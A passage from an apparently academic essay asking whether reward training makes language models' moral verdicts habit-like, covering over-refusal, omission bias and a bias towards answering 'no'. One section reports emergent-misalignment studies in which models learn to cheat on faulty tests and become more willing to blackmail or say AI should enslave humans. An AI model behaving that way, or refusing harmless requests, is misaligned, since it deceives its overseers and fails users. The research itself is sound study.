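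Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The question is harmless, but it resembles a request for help with making poison gas, and the model currently refuses it 80 percent of the time. This is over-refusal. Yuan and colleagues calculate reward by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. With invented scores, five sampled responses might look like this:

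| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal (four samples) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.14 |
| Helpful answer (one sample) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.56 |

The average reward is 0.34, so the helpful answer becomes more likely and the refusal less likely. (GRPO usually also divides the advantages by the spread of the rewards, here 0.28, which gives −0.5 for the refusal and +2 for the helpful answer.) If these were the only two possible responses, each with one adjustable score, an update with a learning rate of 1 and the undivided advantages would raise the chance of a helpful answer from 20 to 24 percent. After five such updates, it would be about 51 percent.

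Now suppose the user asks for instructions that would help them poison someone. A full answer gets a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. The flat refusal still gets 0.2, which is now above average, so the same update makes refusing more likely.

Neither update uses any information about what the user did next. A refusal receives 0.2 whether the user looks up the answer elsewhere or mixes bleach with ammonia. Lambert points out that the standard setup has no state transitions, because the response ends the episode and the next prompt comes from a dataset. This is why the algorithms count as model-free. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) uses the same label for a small network trained with PPO, which it compares with planners that have a model of their environment.

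Q-learning derives its choices from stored values, whereas PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, which change the probabilities of the choices directly. PPO also trains an extra network to learn values that predict the score, but that network isn't part of the finished model.

"Model-free" describes the learning rule here, but a network trained this way might still predict consequences internally. Developers also don't have to train language models this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which a language model predicts the results of actions and a planner searches through those predictions. Reward training can also involve real transitions, such as when a model uses software tools over many steps. PPO and GRPO can still learn from such a task without a model of how the tools respond.

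### Token scores as action values

Although policy gradients work on probabilities, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that one can read action values off a language model. Before the model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Rafailov and colleagues treat the text so far as the situation s and the next token as the action a. If a policy earns as much reward as possible while paying a penalty for straying from its starting point, theory says that

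π(a | s) = e^(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ e^(Q(s,a′)/τ)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens a′, and τ sets how random the choice is. This is the softmax function that Crockett's account uses to turn values into choices, and it is also how language models turn token scores into probabilities. So the scores can play the part of Q. If "No" has a score of 2 and "Yes" a score of 0, and τ is 1, a model choosing between them says "No" 88 percent of the time.

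Rafailov and colleagues worked this out for direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They also looked for signs that such training assigns credit to particular words. After training a fairly small model to summarise Reddit posts, they took a correct summary about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The values implied by the trained model differed mainly at the altered words, although people had only compared whole summaries. The researchers showed only a few examples and did not measure how often this works.

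This reading has limits for moral questions. Every language model has scores that are optimal for some reward function, even a model that nobody has ever rewarded, so a high score for "No" is not evidence that raters liked "No". The scores also don't show how good an option is in absolute terms, because scores of 102 and 100 give the first option the same 88 percent probability as scores of 2 and 0. Finally, an action in this scheme only makes the text longer, so the value of starting an answer with "No" reflects the reward the finished answer would get, not how many people the trolley would kill.

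Comparing the model with itself before reward training is a better way to find out what reward contributed. Under the same theory, τ log(π_after / π_before) measures how much better than average a token is for the reward that training optimised. If the probability of "No" rises from 50 to 88 percent, that of "Yes" falls from 50 to 12 percent, and τ is 1, the expression equals +0.57 for "No" and −1.43 for "Yes".

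### Comparing the stages with human learning

Pretraining resembles learning by observation. Cushman relies on observation to explain why people who have never shot anyone are averse to shooting, and a pretrained model has learned only this way. Its training text describes fights, punishments and apologies, but also contains many arguments about trolley problems, so the model may copy people's verdicts without acquiring anything like their aversion.

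Supervised fine-tuning is closer to the habits that Kevin Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig attribute to repetition alone. Its update is the policy gradient with the advantage fixed at 1, so every example response becomes more likely, whether or not it was good. In the cleaning products example, one such update on a helpful answer would raise its probability from 20 to 55 percent, and a second would raise it to 75 percent. The main difference is that people form habits by repeating their own acts, whereas the model copies responses chosen by others.

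Reward training looks most like the learning in Cushman's account, but the reward has a different source. A child who pushes another child sees them cry and then is scolded, while a model that writes about pushing receives a score for the writing. Yuan and colleagues' graders, for example, score a response using only the prompt and the final answer.

A grader can still consider consequences by predicting them. Under OpenAI's rules for GPT-5, for example, the grader judges whether a response would make a harmful act materially easier. This is a little like the Dyna method, which trains stored values on simulated results, except that here the grader does the simulating. But the grader may predict poorly. *RLHS* (2025) trained AI consultants using raters who saw simulated outcomes of the advice. The resulting models were more useful to people than models trained on immediate reactions, which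 suggests that raters often misjudge the consequences of advice from the text alone. Results that a computer can check are closer to real consequences, but few moral questions have answers of that kind.

Reward also reinforces a language model's moral judgements, because writing "it would be wrong to push him" is an action with its own history of reward. Cushman has to explain how people's reluctance to push becomes a judgement about someone else's push, and Ayars thinks that step is weak. A language model may not need that step, because raters can reward the judgement directly. But the model could then learn to condemn an act without becoming any less likely to carry it out when it works as an agent.

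Cushman's explanation of omission bias, that doing nothing usually has no stored value, doesn't carry over directly to language models. Saying "No" or refusing to help is also an output, and training can make it more or less likely. Suppose a full answer to some type of request gets a safety score of 0 with probability q, and otherwise scores 0.9. Its average score is 0.9 × (1 − q). A flat refusal that scores 0.2 does better only if q is above 0.78, but a refusal that offers useful alternatives and scores 0.6 does better once q is above 0.33. The way developers score refusals therefore affects how risky a full answer must be before training favors refusing.

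If a model rates harmful acts as worse than harmful omissions, it may have learned this from human writing, or from raters who penalized bad advice to act more than bad advice not to act. Refusing to answer is also different from recommending inaction. Answering "no" means recommending inaction if the question is whether to push the man, but it means recommending pushing him if the question is whether to leave him alone.

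### What a reward attaches to

An update that makes one of a language model's responses less likely also affects its responses to other prompts. The model has no separate entries to update, unlike a learner with a table of stored values, which can change one entry and leave the rest alone. Suppose raters give a low score to a response that recommends pushing the man off the bridge. The model might become less likely to use that wording, to approve of acts involving physical force, to rely on cost-benefit reasoning, or to write as a ruthless character. The low score is equally consistent with all of these changes, but they lead to different answers in the next case.

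Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this ambiguity in a very simple setting. They used PPO to train small networks to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then let them choose between pairs of other objects. The networks mostly chose by shape, although reward could not have favoured shape over colour because the training goal always had both. Their learned preferences also persisted after a second round of training with a different goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the network learned less about the new one. Moral decisions are very different from maze navigation, but reward training would probably also build on distinctions that a language model already makes after pretraining.

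The best evidence from language models concerns emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task causes harmful behaviour in unrelated conversations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose example responses contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a set of questions mostly unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did, and GPT-4.1 did so about 50 percent of the time after the same fine-tuning.

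In another version, the code was the same but the users asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. The models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. If the models had learned only from the wording of the responses, the two versions should have had the same effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intent the examples imply. Wording still mattered somewhat, because the models gave more misaligned answers when the questions asked for a reply formatted as code.

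These models learned by imitation, but reward can have a similar effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for insecure code or for bad advice on health, law or car maintenance. Many of the resulting models became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information about how to behave than a full example does. In their written reasoning, some took on another character, such as a "bad boy". The researchers also found a feature inside GPT-4o that they linked to a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

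Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, kept the rewarded act the same and changed only what the prompt said about it. They used GRPO to train an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which the model could pass by cheating. It learned to cheat almost every time and became more willing to do things like blackmail someone or frame a colleague. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still learned to cheat but was barely more misaligned than models that had never cheated. This is hard to explain if reward reinforces only a type of act. However, Jose and Stastny report that another team found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models it tested.

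Researchers also tried to change the model's opinion before reward training, using about 56,000 training documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model then gave favourable answers about cheating, even when challenged. But after the same reward training, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. A model's statements about an act may therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn when the act is rewarded.

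Other researchers doubt that character explains much of this. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could predict which questions would get harmful answers from the distance between the original model's internal representations of each question and of the training data. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing their content roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. They also found that the internal direction associated with misalignment differed between models trained on advice and those trained on code. This is hard to reconcile with *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which found a shared set of directions across four unrelated domains.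 Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero.

The effect is also less dependable than early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It usually appeared late enough in training that stopping earlier would have avoided it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes some of the reported behaviour to incidental features of the data, such as response length. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested 8 models on 13 training sets and found that models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate could do so in quite different ways. They regard the reason for the spread as an open question.

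Training can probably teach a model more than particular wordings, and its effects usually seem strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. It is less certain that training often changes something like the model's character. These experiments provide little evidence about decision strategies, because giving bad advice is not a way of deciding between a rule and a calculation. Maier and colleagues found that people can learn which way of deciding to trust, and a model might too if reward consistently favoured one.

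### Five predictions

A model could also copy most of the patterns below from human writing. A pattern is therefore better evidence for the reward account if it appears or grows during reward training, or if it matches raters' preferences where those differ from what people usually write.

A language model also differs from the rat in a devaluation test because the situation it responds to is the whole prompt, including any consequences the prompt states. Model-free training can teach it to respond differently to "the fall will kill him" and "the fall will not hurt him" if both kinds of prompt were common in training. The model should therefore behave like the full rat mainly when familiar acts have unfamiliar results.

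If model-free reward training shapes a model's moral verdicts, then:

1. **Verdicts follow features of the act that raters penalised.** The model should judge an act more harshly when its description resembles responses or requests that scored badly, even if the outcome is the same as in an alternative it accepts.
2. **The favoured form of response follows the history of reward.** If "No", a refusal or a cautious non-answer usually scored well, the model should overuse it, even where a change in the question reverses what it means.
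3. **Verdicts lag when consequences change.** When a prompt makes a usually harmful act harmless, or greatly increases the good it does, the verdict should change less than the model's own account of what matters would require.
4. **Deliberation makes verdicts track outcomes more closely.** A model that works through the consequences before answering should respond more to the number of lives at stake, and less to features such as physical force.
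5. **Changing what developers reward changes the model's judgement.** The change should stay close to the trained cases if the model has learned about a type of act, and should extend to unfamiliar dilemmas if it has learned a strategy.

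## Planning in models trained by model-free methods

A model trained by a model-free method doesn't necessarily decide in a model-free way, though the five predictions assume that it does. This is the main objection to comparing language models with people who act from habit. Training changes a network's parameters, or weights. Each time the network responds, it uses the finished weights to run a separate computation, which might include predicting outcomes and comparing them.

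The distinction between a learning rule and the computation it produces hardly matters for a learner with a table of stored values, but it matters for a large network, which can carry out many kinds of computation. The same model-free rule could train two networks to play chess, one that recognises familiar positions and another that looks several moves ahead. The learning rule is model-free for both networks, but the learned computation is model-free only for the first.

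### Learning a way to learn

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, showed that this can happen in the two-step task. They used a model-free method to train a small recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next in its own activity, on many short episodes of the task. At each step, the network received its previous action and the resulting reward as inputs. In each episode, one of the two second screens, chosen at random, gave a reward 90 percent of the time, and the other did so 10 percent of the time. Across all episodes, each first choice led to its usual screen 75 percent of the time.

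The researchers then froze the weights to stop further training and recorded the network's choices in new episodes. After a rare transition followed by a reward, the network tended to switch its choice, as a planner would.

A model-free rule can produce this behaviour because the situation it responds to includes the recent history. The table shows the chance of a reward on the second trial of an episode, given what happened on the first.

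| First trial | If the network repeats its choice | If it switches |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 66% | 34% |
| Common transition, no reward | 34% | 66% |
| Rare transition, reward | 34% | 66% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 66% | 34% |

After a reward on the blue screen, there is a 90 percent chance that blue is the good screen. If choosing left led there through a rare transition, choosing right is more likely to lead back. The training rule doesn't require this reasoning. It makes switching more likely after a rare transition and a reward because, over many episodes, switching in that situation is rewarded about twice as often as repeating the choice.

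The network probably learned something general about how to use its past results, rather than memorising a response to every history. A trial has eight possible outcomes (two choices, two screens, reward or no reward), so nine trials have about 134 million possible histories. When the researchers removed the reward from its inputs, the network performed at chance.

In a later study, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) obtained the same pattern of choices from eight separately trained networks. They also compared one network's prediction errors with those that each type of learner should produce. The errors expected of a planner accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the network's errors, while those expected of a model-free learner accounted for almost none. They propose that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in much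 the same way. If they are right, some human planning is a product of model-free learning, and accounts of human moral judgement also need to separate the learning rule from what it produces.

Freezing the weights shows that the network was learning through its activity, but neither study changed a plan inside the network to see whether its choices changed too. In 2016, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the choices could be interpreted in other ways. The network might keep track of which screen is currently good and have a stored habit for each case, such as "go left when pink is good". It could then switch after a reward that followed a rare transition, without predicting where left leads. The 2018 study analyzed how choices depended on the previous five trials and ruled out one model-free alternative, but such a habit would be hard to distinguish from planning while the transitions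 stay fixed. An experimenter would have to reverse the transitions and see how quickly the network adjusted.

The training tasks also affect what a network learns this way. In a simpler game with two slot machines, networks trained on machines with linked payouts did well on other linked machines but worse than usual on independent ones. A language model might likewise respond to consequences only in the kinds of problem where training made this useful.

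### Plans inside a game-playing agent

Researchers can learn more by looking inside a network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by a model-free method over 250 million steps of play and had no built-in model of the game.

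Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts differently because of them. To look for such sequences, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Combined, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

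The agent also seemed to improve its plans before acting. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps, the plans they decoded became more accurate predictions of its later actions. In some puzzles, the decoded plan began with an obvious route that wouldn't work and then changed to a longer one that would. The main evidence that the agent evaluated its plans comes from these examples rather than from a measurement.

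The researchers then changed the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long route. The probes had associated certain patterns in the agent's activity with never using the short route and with setting off along the long one. The researchers added these patterns to its activity and, for comparison, random patterns of similar strength. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route when they added patterns to each of its three layers.

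| | Agent's own route: plan pattern | Agent's own route: random pattern | Box's route: plan pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Layer 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Layer 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random patterns sometimes worked too, and their results varied widely, so the evidence is weakest for moving boxes by changing the first layer. Overall, though, the agent's behaviour clearly depended on the plans.

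A model-free learning rule can produce a planner, at least when the task requires planning. Sokoban players do badly if they don't look ahead, and the agent Bush and colleagues studied had a network that ran three rounds of computation before every move. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. A language model whose raters reward verdicts that sound right might gain little from predicting consequences, even if its network could do so.

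### Words chosen ahead of time

Language models sometimes choose a word well before they write it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models from 2024, completes a rhyming couplet. After a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that they could link to a concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

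To test whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed them and strengthened one for "green". This changed the last word of the line, but only when done at the line break. They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 percent of cases. It often rewrote the rest of the line to fit, for example by changing a line about a peaceful night into one about a green meadow.

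The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Other models seem to plan less. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested open models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme well. But when they replaced the activity there with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, only one model, Gemma-3-27B, regularly changed its rhyme, in up to 63 percent of attempts. The others hardly ever did. They kept relying on the last word of the first line while they wrote the second, so the information at the line break had almost no effect.

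*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probing the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved around a simple grid. Before the model wrote out any reasoning, this activity contained a rough map and information about several future moves. Afterwards, it was more focused on the next move. Here too, decoding a plan doesn't show that the model's choice depended on it.

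Planning a rhyme also differs from planning in the moral accounts, because a model can pick "rabbit" in advance without predicting how its answer will affect anyone. To test for the second kind of planning in a trolley verdict, we would check whether the model represents the deaths that each option leads to, and whether changing that representation changes the verdict. We also can't tell from early word choice which stage of training produced it. Human poets plan their rhymes, so a model might learn to do the same just by learning to predict their verse.

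### The two-step task as a test of language models

Psychologists have given language models the two-step task. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, concluded that GPT-3 solved it in a deliberate, model-based way. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, tested 35 models and found that larger ones generally planned more. GPT-4's planning score was well above the average person's, and prompting models to take a step back before choosing increased their scores. All these models are now several generations old.

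In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) seem at first to have found the opposite. They gave Llama 3 70B a simplified version of the task, and Q-learning described its choices better than a model that ignored later rewards or one that repeated past choices. They also found a feature inside the network whose activity had a correlation of 0.58 with Q-learning's prediction error. When they switched it off, Llama earned less and behaved less like a Q-learner. Switching off an unrelated feature in the same layer did not make its choices less like Q-learning.

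The researchers emphasise that Llama was trained only to predict text. A network's activity can therefore carry out something like model-free learning even when no reward has shaped its weights, the reverse of what happened in Wang and colleagues' networks. But the study doesn't show that Llama was acting from habit rather than planning. In the version of the task used to compare its choices, each action always led to the same place, so there were no rare transitions, and the researchers did not include a planner among the models they compared.

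In *NeuReasoner*, Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) ran the CogBench tasks on three sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer directly or after extended reasoning. Their two-step test was a single session of about 25 trials. If 30 percent of transitions are rare, only seven or eight trials would separate a habit learner from a planner, so a single score would mean little. With enough structured prompting, the larger models did as well without extended reasoning as with it on arithmetic, programming and learning from reward, but not on tasks about risk. This bears on where planning comes from, because some abilities that seem to come from a later stage of training may already be available without it.

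A good score on the two-step task may also reflect familiarity with it. Researchers have used the task since 2011, and many papers explain that a planner switches its first choice after a rare transition leads to a reward. A model that has read them might recognise the task and reproduce this pattern. Coda-Forno and colleagues point out that a program generates many of their experiments afresh, so a model is less likely to have seen the same questions. But the program varies the rewards and keeps the structure that the papers describe.

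Language models may also score above the human average on planning partly because they don't have to remember their earlier choices and the results, which CogBench included in each prompt. People do have to remember them, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) cites evidence that people plan less in this task when something else occupies their working memory.

One way to deal with familiarity is to disguise the task. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a different game in which players choose which potion to make and try to discover its recipe. They tested five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People gradually learned a range of recipes, but most of the models either kept making one potion they had worked out or did surprisingly badly. The conclusions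 held when the researchers replaced potions and ingredients with invented words, so memories of similar games probably don't explain them. Either habit or planning could produce the repetition, since a planner whose only goal was to succeed on every trial would also stick with a recipe that works.

Renaming the elements of the two-step task might not be enough to disguise it, because a model could still recognise its structure. A stronger test would also change the structure so that the textbook strategy fails, for instance by making the rare transitions common halfway through.

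### Between habit and planning

A network might also use a method that is neither simple habit nor full planning. One possibility is to store predictions of future situations instead of future reward. Researchers call this a successor representation. For each situation s, the learner stores M(s,s′), the number of times it expects to visit each other situation s′, with later visits counting for less. It then calculates

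V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) × R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward in s′. In the earlier example of the animal and the box, M from the corridor to the box would be 0.9, so food worth 1 gives the corridor a value of 0.9. If the animal learns that the box now holds poison worth −5, the value falls to −4.5 at once. Such an animal would pass a devaluation test. But if someone moved the box elsewhere, the animal would keep walking down the corridor until it had learned new predictions.

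A moral judge of this type would respond to some changes in consequences and not others. If it has stored a link between pushing and injury, learning that injuries now heal instantly would change the value it assigns to a push, but learning that a net will catch the man who is pushed would not. Demircan and colleagues found some evidence that language models can learn predictive links of this kind. They showed Llama a long random walk among linked words, and some of the model's internal features correlated strongly with the successor representation of the network of links.

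A model-free learner could also acquire a habit of planning. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) treats thinking as an action that such a learner can choose because it has led to reward. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and thinking subtracts 0.1. If thinking raises the chance of a correct answer from 50 to 80 percent, the expected reward is 0.7 with thinking and 0.5 without it. If thinking raises the chance only from 95 to 99 percent, the expected reward is 0.89 with thinking and 0.95 without it. The learner would learn to think about the first kind of problem but not the second. A language model could therefore plan carefully in mathematics but answer moral questions from habit, if familiar verdicts had usually scored well without calculation.

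### Testing the computation

The comparison with human habit therefore has to rest on how a model behaves in each type of case, not on developers' use of PPO or GRPO. A model that plans in one type of case may not plan in another. The most useful tests are versions of the devaluation test with a change that training is unlikely to have covered. Researchers should separately check that the model has understood the change.

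The five predictions do not distinguish habit from planning equally well. A network could plan and still judge acts by features that raters penalised, because the outcome it predicts might be the raters' approval. It could overuse refusals for the same reason, and it would change its verdicts if developers changed what they rewarded. The prediction that verdicts lag when consequences change is a better test, but a network that plans only for approval might keep its verdict if it predicts that raters will dislike any answer that endorses a push.

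## Acts, omissions, means and wording in models' verdicts

The first two predictions are that a model judges an act harshly if the act has features that raters penalised, and that the model overuses whatever form of answer usually scored well. Either tendency could cause omission bias. The model might recommend inaction because raters disliked advice to do harmful things, or because the answer that recommends inaction is usually "no" and the model has learned to favour that word.

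### Inaction and the word "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with people in four studies. In the first, they gave 22 dilemmas to a representative US sample of 285 people and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. In 13 of the dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide, a moral rule favoured one option and cost-benefit reasoning favoured the other. The other nine, such as whether to save water during a drought, were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicted with the common good.

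The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas they usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), a news report on the paper, reports that this was true whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. That counts somewhat against the first prediction as an explanation. If the models were avoiding types of act that raters had penalised, we would expect them to prefer inaction mainly when acting broke a rule.

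Another news report, 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, gives an idea of the size of the bias. Some questions were about helping others, such as whether to leave a job that you hate but that does a lot of good. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it required only leaving things as they were. If preferences for altruism and inaction simply add up, as values do in Crockett's account, these figures imply that the two were equally strong. Either one alone would have led the models to choose the option it favored 92 percent of the time when the choice was otherwise evenly balanced.

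In most yes-or-no questions about an act, "no" also means inaction, so a study needs questions in which the two come apart. For the job example, the two biases give these answers:

| Question | Answer from a bias towards inaction | Answer from a bias towards "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Do you quit? | No | No |
| Do you stay? | Yes | No |

Suppose a model answers yes to "Do you quit?" 20 percent of the time and yes to "Do you stay?" 50 percent of the time. A consistent model's two figures would add up to 100 percent, but these add up to 70, so the model leans towards "no" by 30 points. Averaged over the two wordings, its answers favor staying 65 percent of the time. A researcher who asked only "Do you quit?" would have put the rate of staying at 80 percent and overestimated the omission bias.

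Cheung and colleagues' second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas to make this comparison. The models still showed omission bias, and most were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People showed no such bias. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4o was the only exception among the models.

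The third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The average difference between "yes" and "no" answers was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models. According to 404 Media, the questions asked whether someone would be in the wrong for doing something and whether they would be in the wrong for not doing it. Someone who thinks either choice would be fine can consistently answer no to both. Such answers might account for part of the models' bias, but people rarely gave them to the same questions.

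### Why "no" could be a learned response

Cushman attributes human omission bias to doing nothing having no stored value. That can't explain a bias towards "no", because answering no to "Do you stay?" means quitting, which is an act. But training can reward a language model for the word "no" itself. People who ask a chatbot whether they may do something are often asking about something dubious, so "no" may well have been the better answer more often than "yes".

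Suppose that "no" was the better answer to 80 percent of such questions in training, and that the model learned an equally strong general bias towards "no". In the softmax formula, this bias adds 1.39 to the score for "no". The model then adds its assessment of the particular case. The table shows how often it would say "no".

| How strongly the case itself favours the right answer | When "no" is right | When "yes" is right |
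|---|---|---|
| Weakly (60%) | 86% | 73% |
| Strongly (95%) | 99% | 17% |

The model usually answers no to both a question and its opposite in the close case, but usually answers both correctly in the clear case. So if the bias is a learned tendency of this kind, it should be largest in the dilemmas that are hardest for the model to decide.

Later results fit this. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, estimated each model's opinion of 20 dilemmas from its ratings on a scale, then asked for yes-or-no answers to the same dilemmas. The wording made little difference when a model had a firm opinion, but opposite wordings could produce very different verdicts when its rating was near the middle. In those cases, a given model's verdicts consistently shifted in one direction.

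However, a model could also acquire a lean towards "no" without reward. If most of the example responses to such questions in supervised fine-tuning began with "no", a model trained to imitate them would acquire the same lean.

### When in training the biases appear

Cheung and colleagues' fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one that had only been pretrained on text, the chatbot version, and Centaur, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning Llama on people's choices in psychology experiments. The chatbot version was strongly biased toward omission and toward answering "no", while the pretrained version and Centaur were not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably arise when developers fine-tune models to be chatbots.

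The pretrained version alone would be weak evidence for this. Pretrained models don't reliably answer questions, and a model that answered at random would say yes half the time to every wording, so it would seem to have neither bias. Centaur is a better comparison because it was fine-tuned to make choices in experiments. Its results suggest that fine-tuning on just any data doesn't produce these biases, and that something specific to chatbot training does.

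The study can't show which part of chatbot training causes the biases, because supervised fine-tuning and reward training both normally come between the pretrained model and the chatbot. There are at least three possibilities. The example responses used in fine-tuning may already have contained the biases, reward training may have created them, or the examples may have produced a slight bias that reward training then strengthened. The Centaur results don't rule out the first possibility, because Centaur was trained on human choices, not on example responses written for a chatbot.

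Researchers could separate these by asking the same questions of a model saved after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after reward training. If the bias towards "no" appeared only after the last step, reward would be the likely cause. If the developers had released their reward model, researchers could also use it to score "yes" and "no" answers to pairs of opposite questions. Higher scores for "no" on both questions in a pair would be direct evidence for the second prediction.

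Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's responses are not enough to detect such biases. This seems right, because one rater who sees "No, you shouldn't quit" and another who sees "No, you shouldn't stay" may both find the advice sensible. Neither would notice the contradiction unless shown both answers.

### Newer models and different labels

Huang used dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues to test ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 1.35 million trials. Huang sometimes asked whether the model approved of a course of action and sometimes whether it opposed it. A model that answers "no" to both might be biased towards the word "no" or towards whichever answer comes last, since prompts usually list "yes" first. To tell these apart, Huang also reversed the order of the answers.

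In other trials, the model answered with a letter, for example A for yes and B for no, and Huang varied which letter stood for which answer. A bias toward only the word "no" would disappear in these trials. If a model still chooses the letter for "yes" too often, whatever the question, Huang calls this verdict attachment, a bias toward the affirmative verdict itself.

The table gives results for three models without extended reasoning, on a scale from −1 to 1. Negative numbers in the first three columns mean a bias towards "no" when the prompt lists it last. The total for Claude Sonnet 4.5 means that its rates of saying yes to the two opposite questions added up to 9 percent instead of 100.

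| | Total yes–no bias | Due to the word | Due to the order | Preference for the affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models fit the second prediction closely. Their bias depended on the printed word and its place in the prompt, and largely disappeared when letters replaced the words. One would expect this if training had made a particular response more likely, but not if the models disapproved of the acts. The result also answers the objection that a neutral person can consistently say no to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", because a neutral model would give the letter for "no" as often as the word itself.

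GPT-5.6 Luna's results are harder to explain. Its ordinary yes–no bias was close to zero, yet the model preferred whichever label meant "yes". This preference may depend on the question. When Huang replaced the approve and oppose questions with questions about two opposite actions, the preference fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, which was not reliably different from zero. Newer models were not generally less biased than older ones.

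The companies may have rewarded different answers, as a supporter of the reward account could argue. But an unknown reward history can explain a bias in either direction, so researchers can test the account's prediction only when they know which answers the companies rewarded.

Huang also asked the models to describe in their own words what they would do, and had other models classify the responses. The models chose one option in 97.5 percent of these responses, and their choices agreed well with their earlier ratings on a scale (a typical correlation of 0.87). So these models seem to favour the same options fairly consistently, and a yes-or-no question can hide this. If reward training did produce the bias towards "no", it affected how some models report a verdict more than which option they favour.

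### An omission test that "no" can pass

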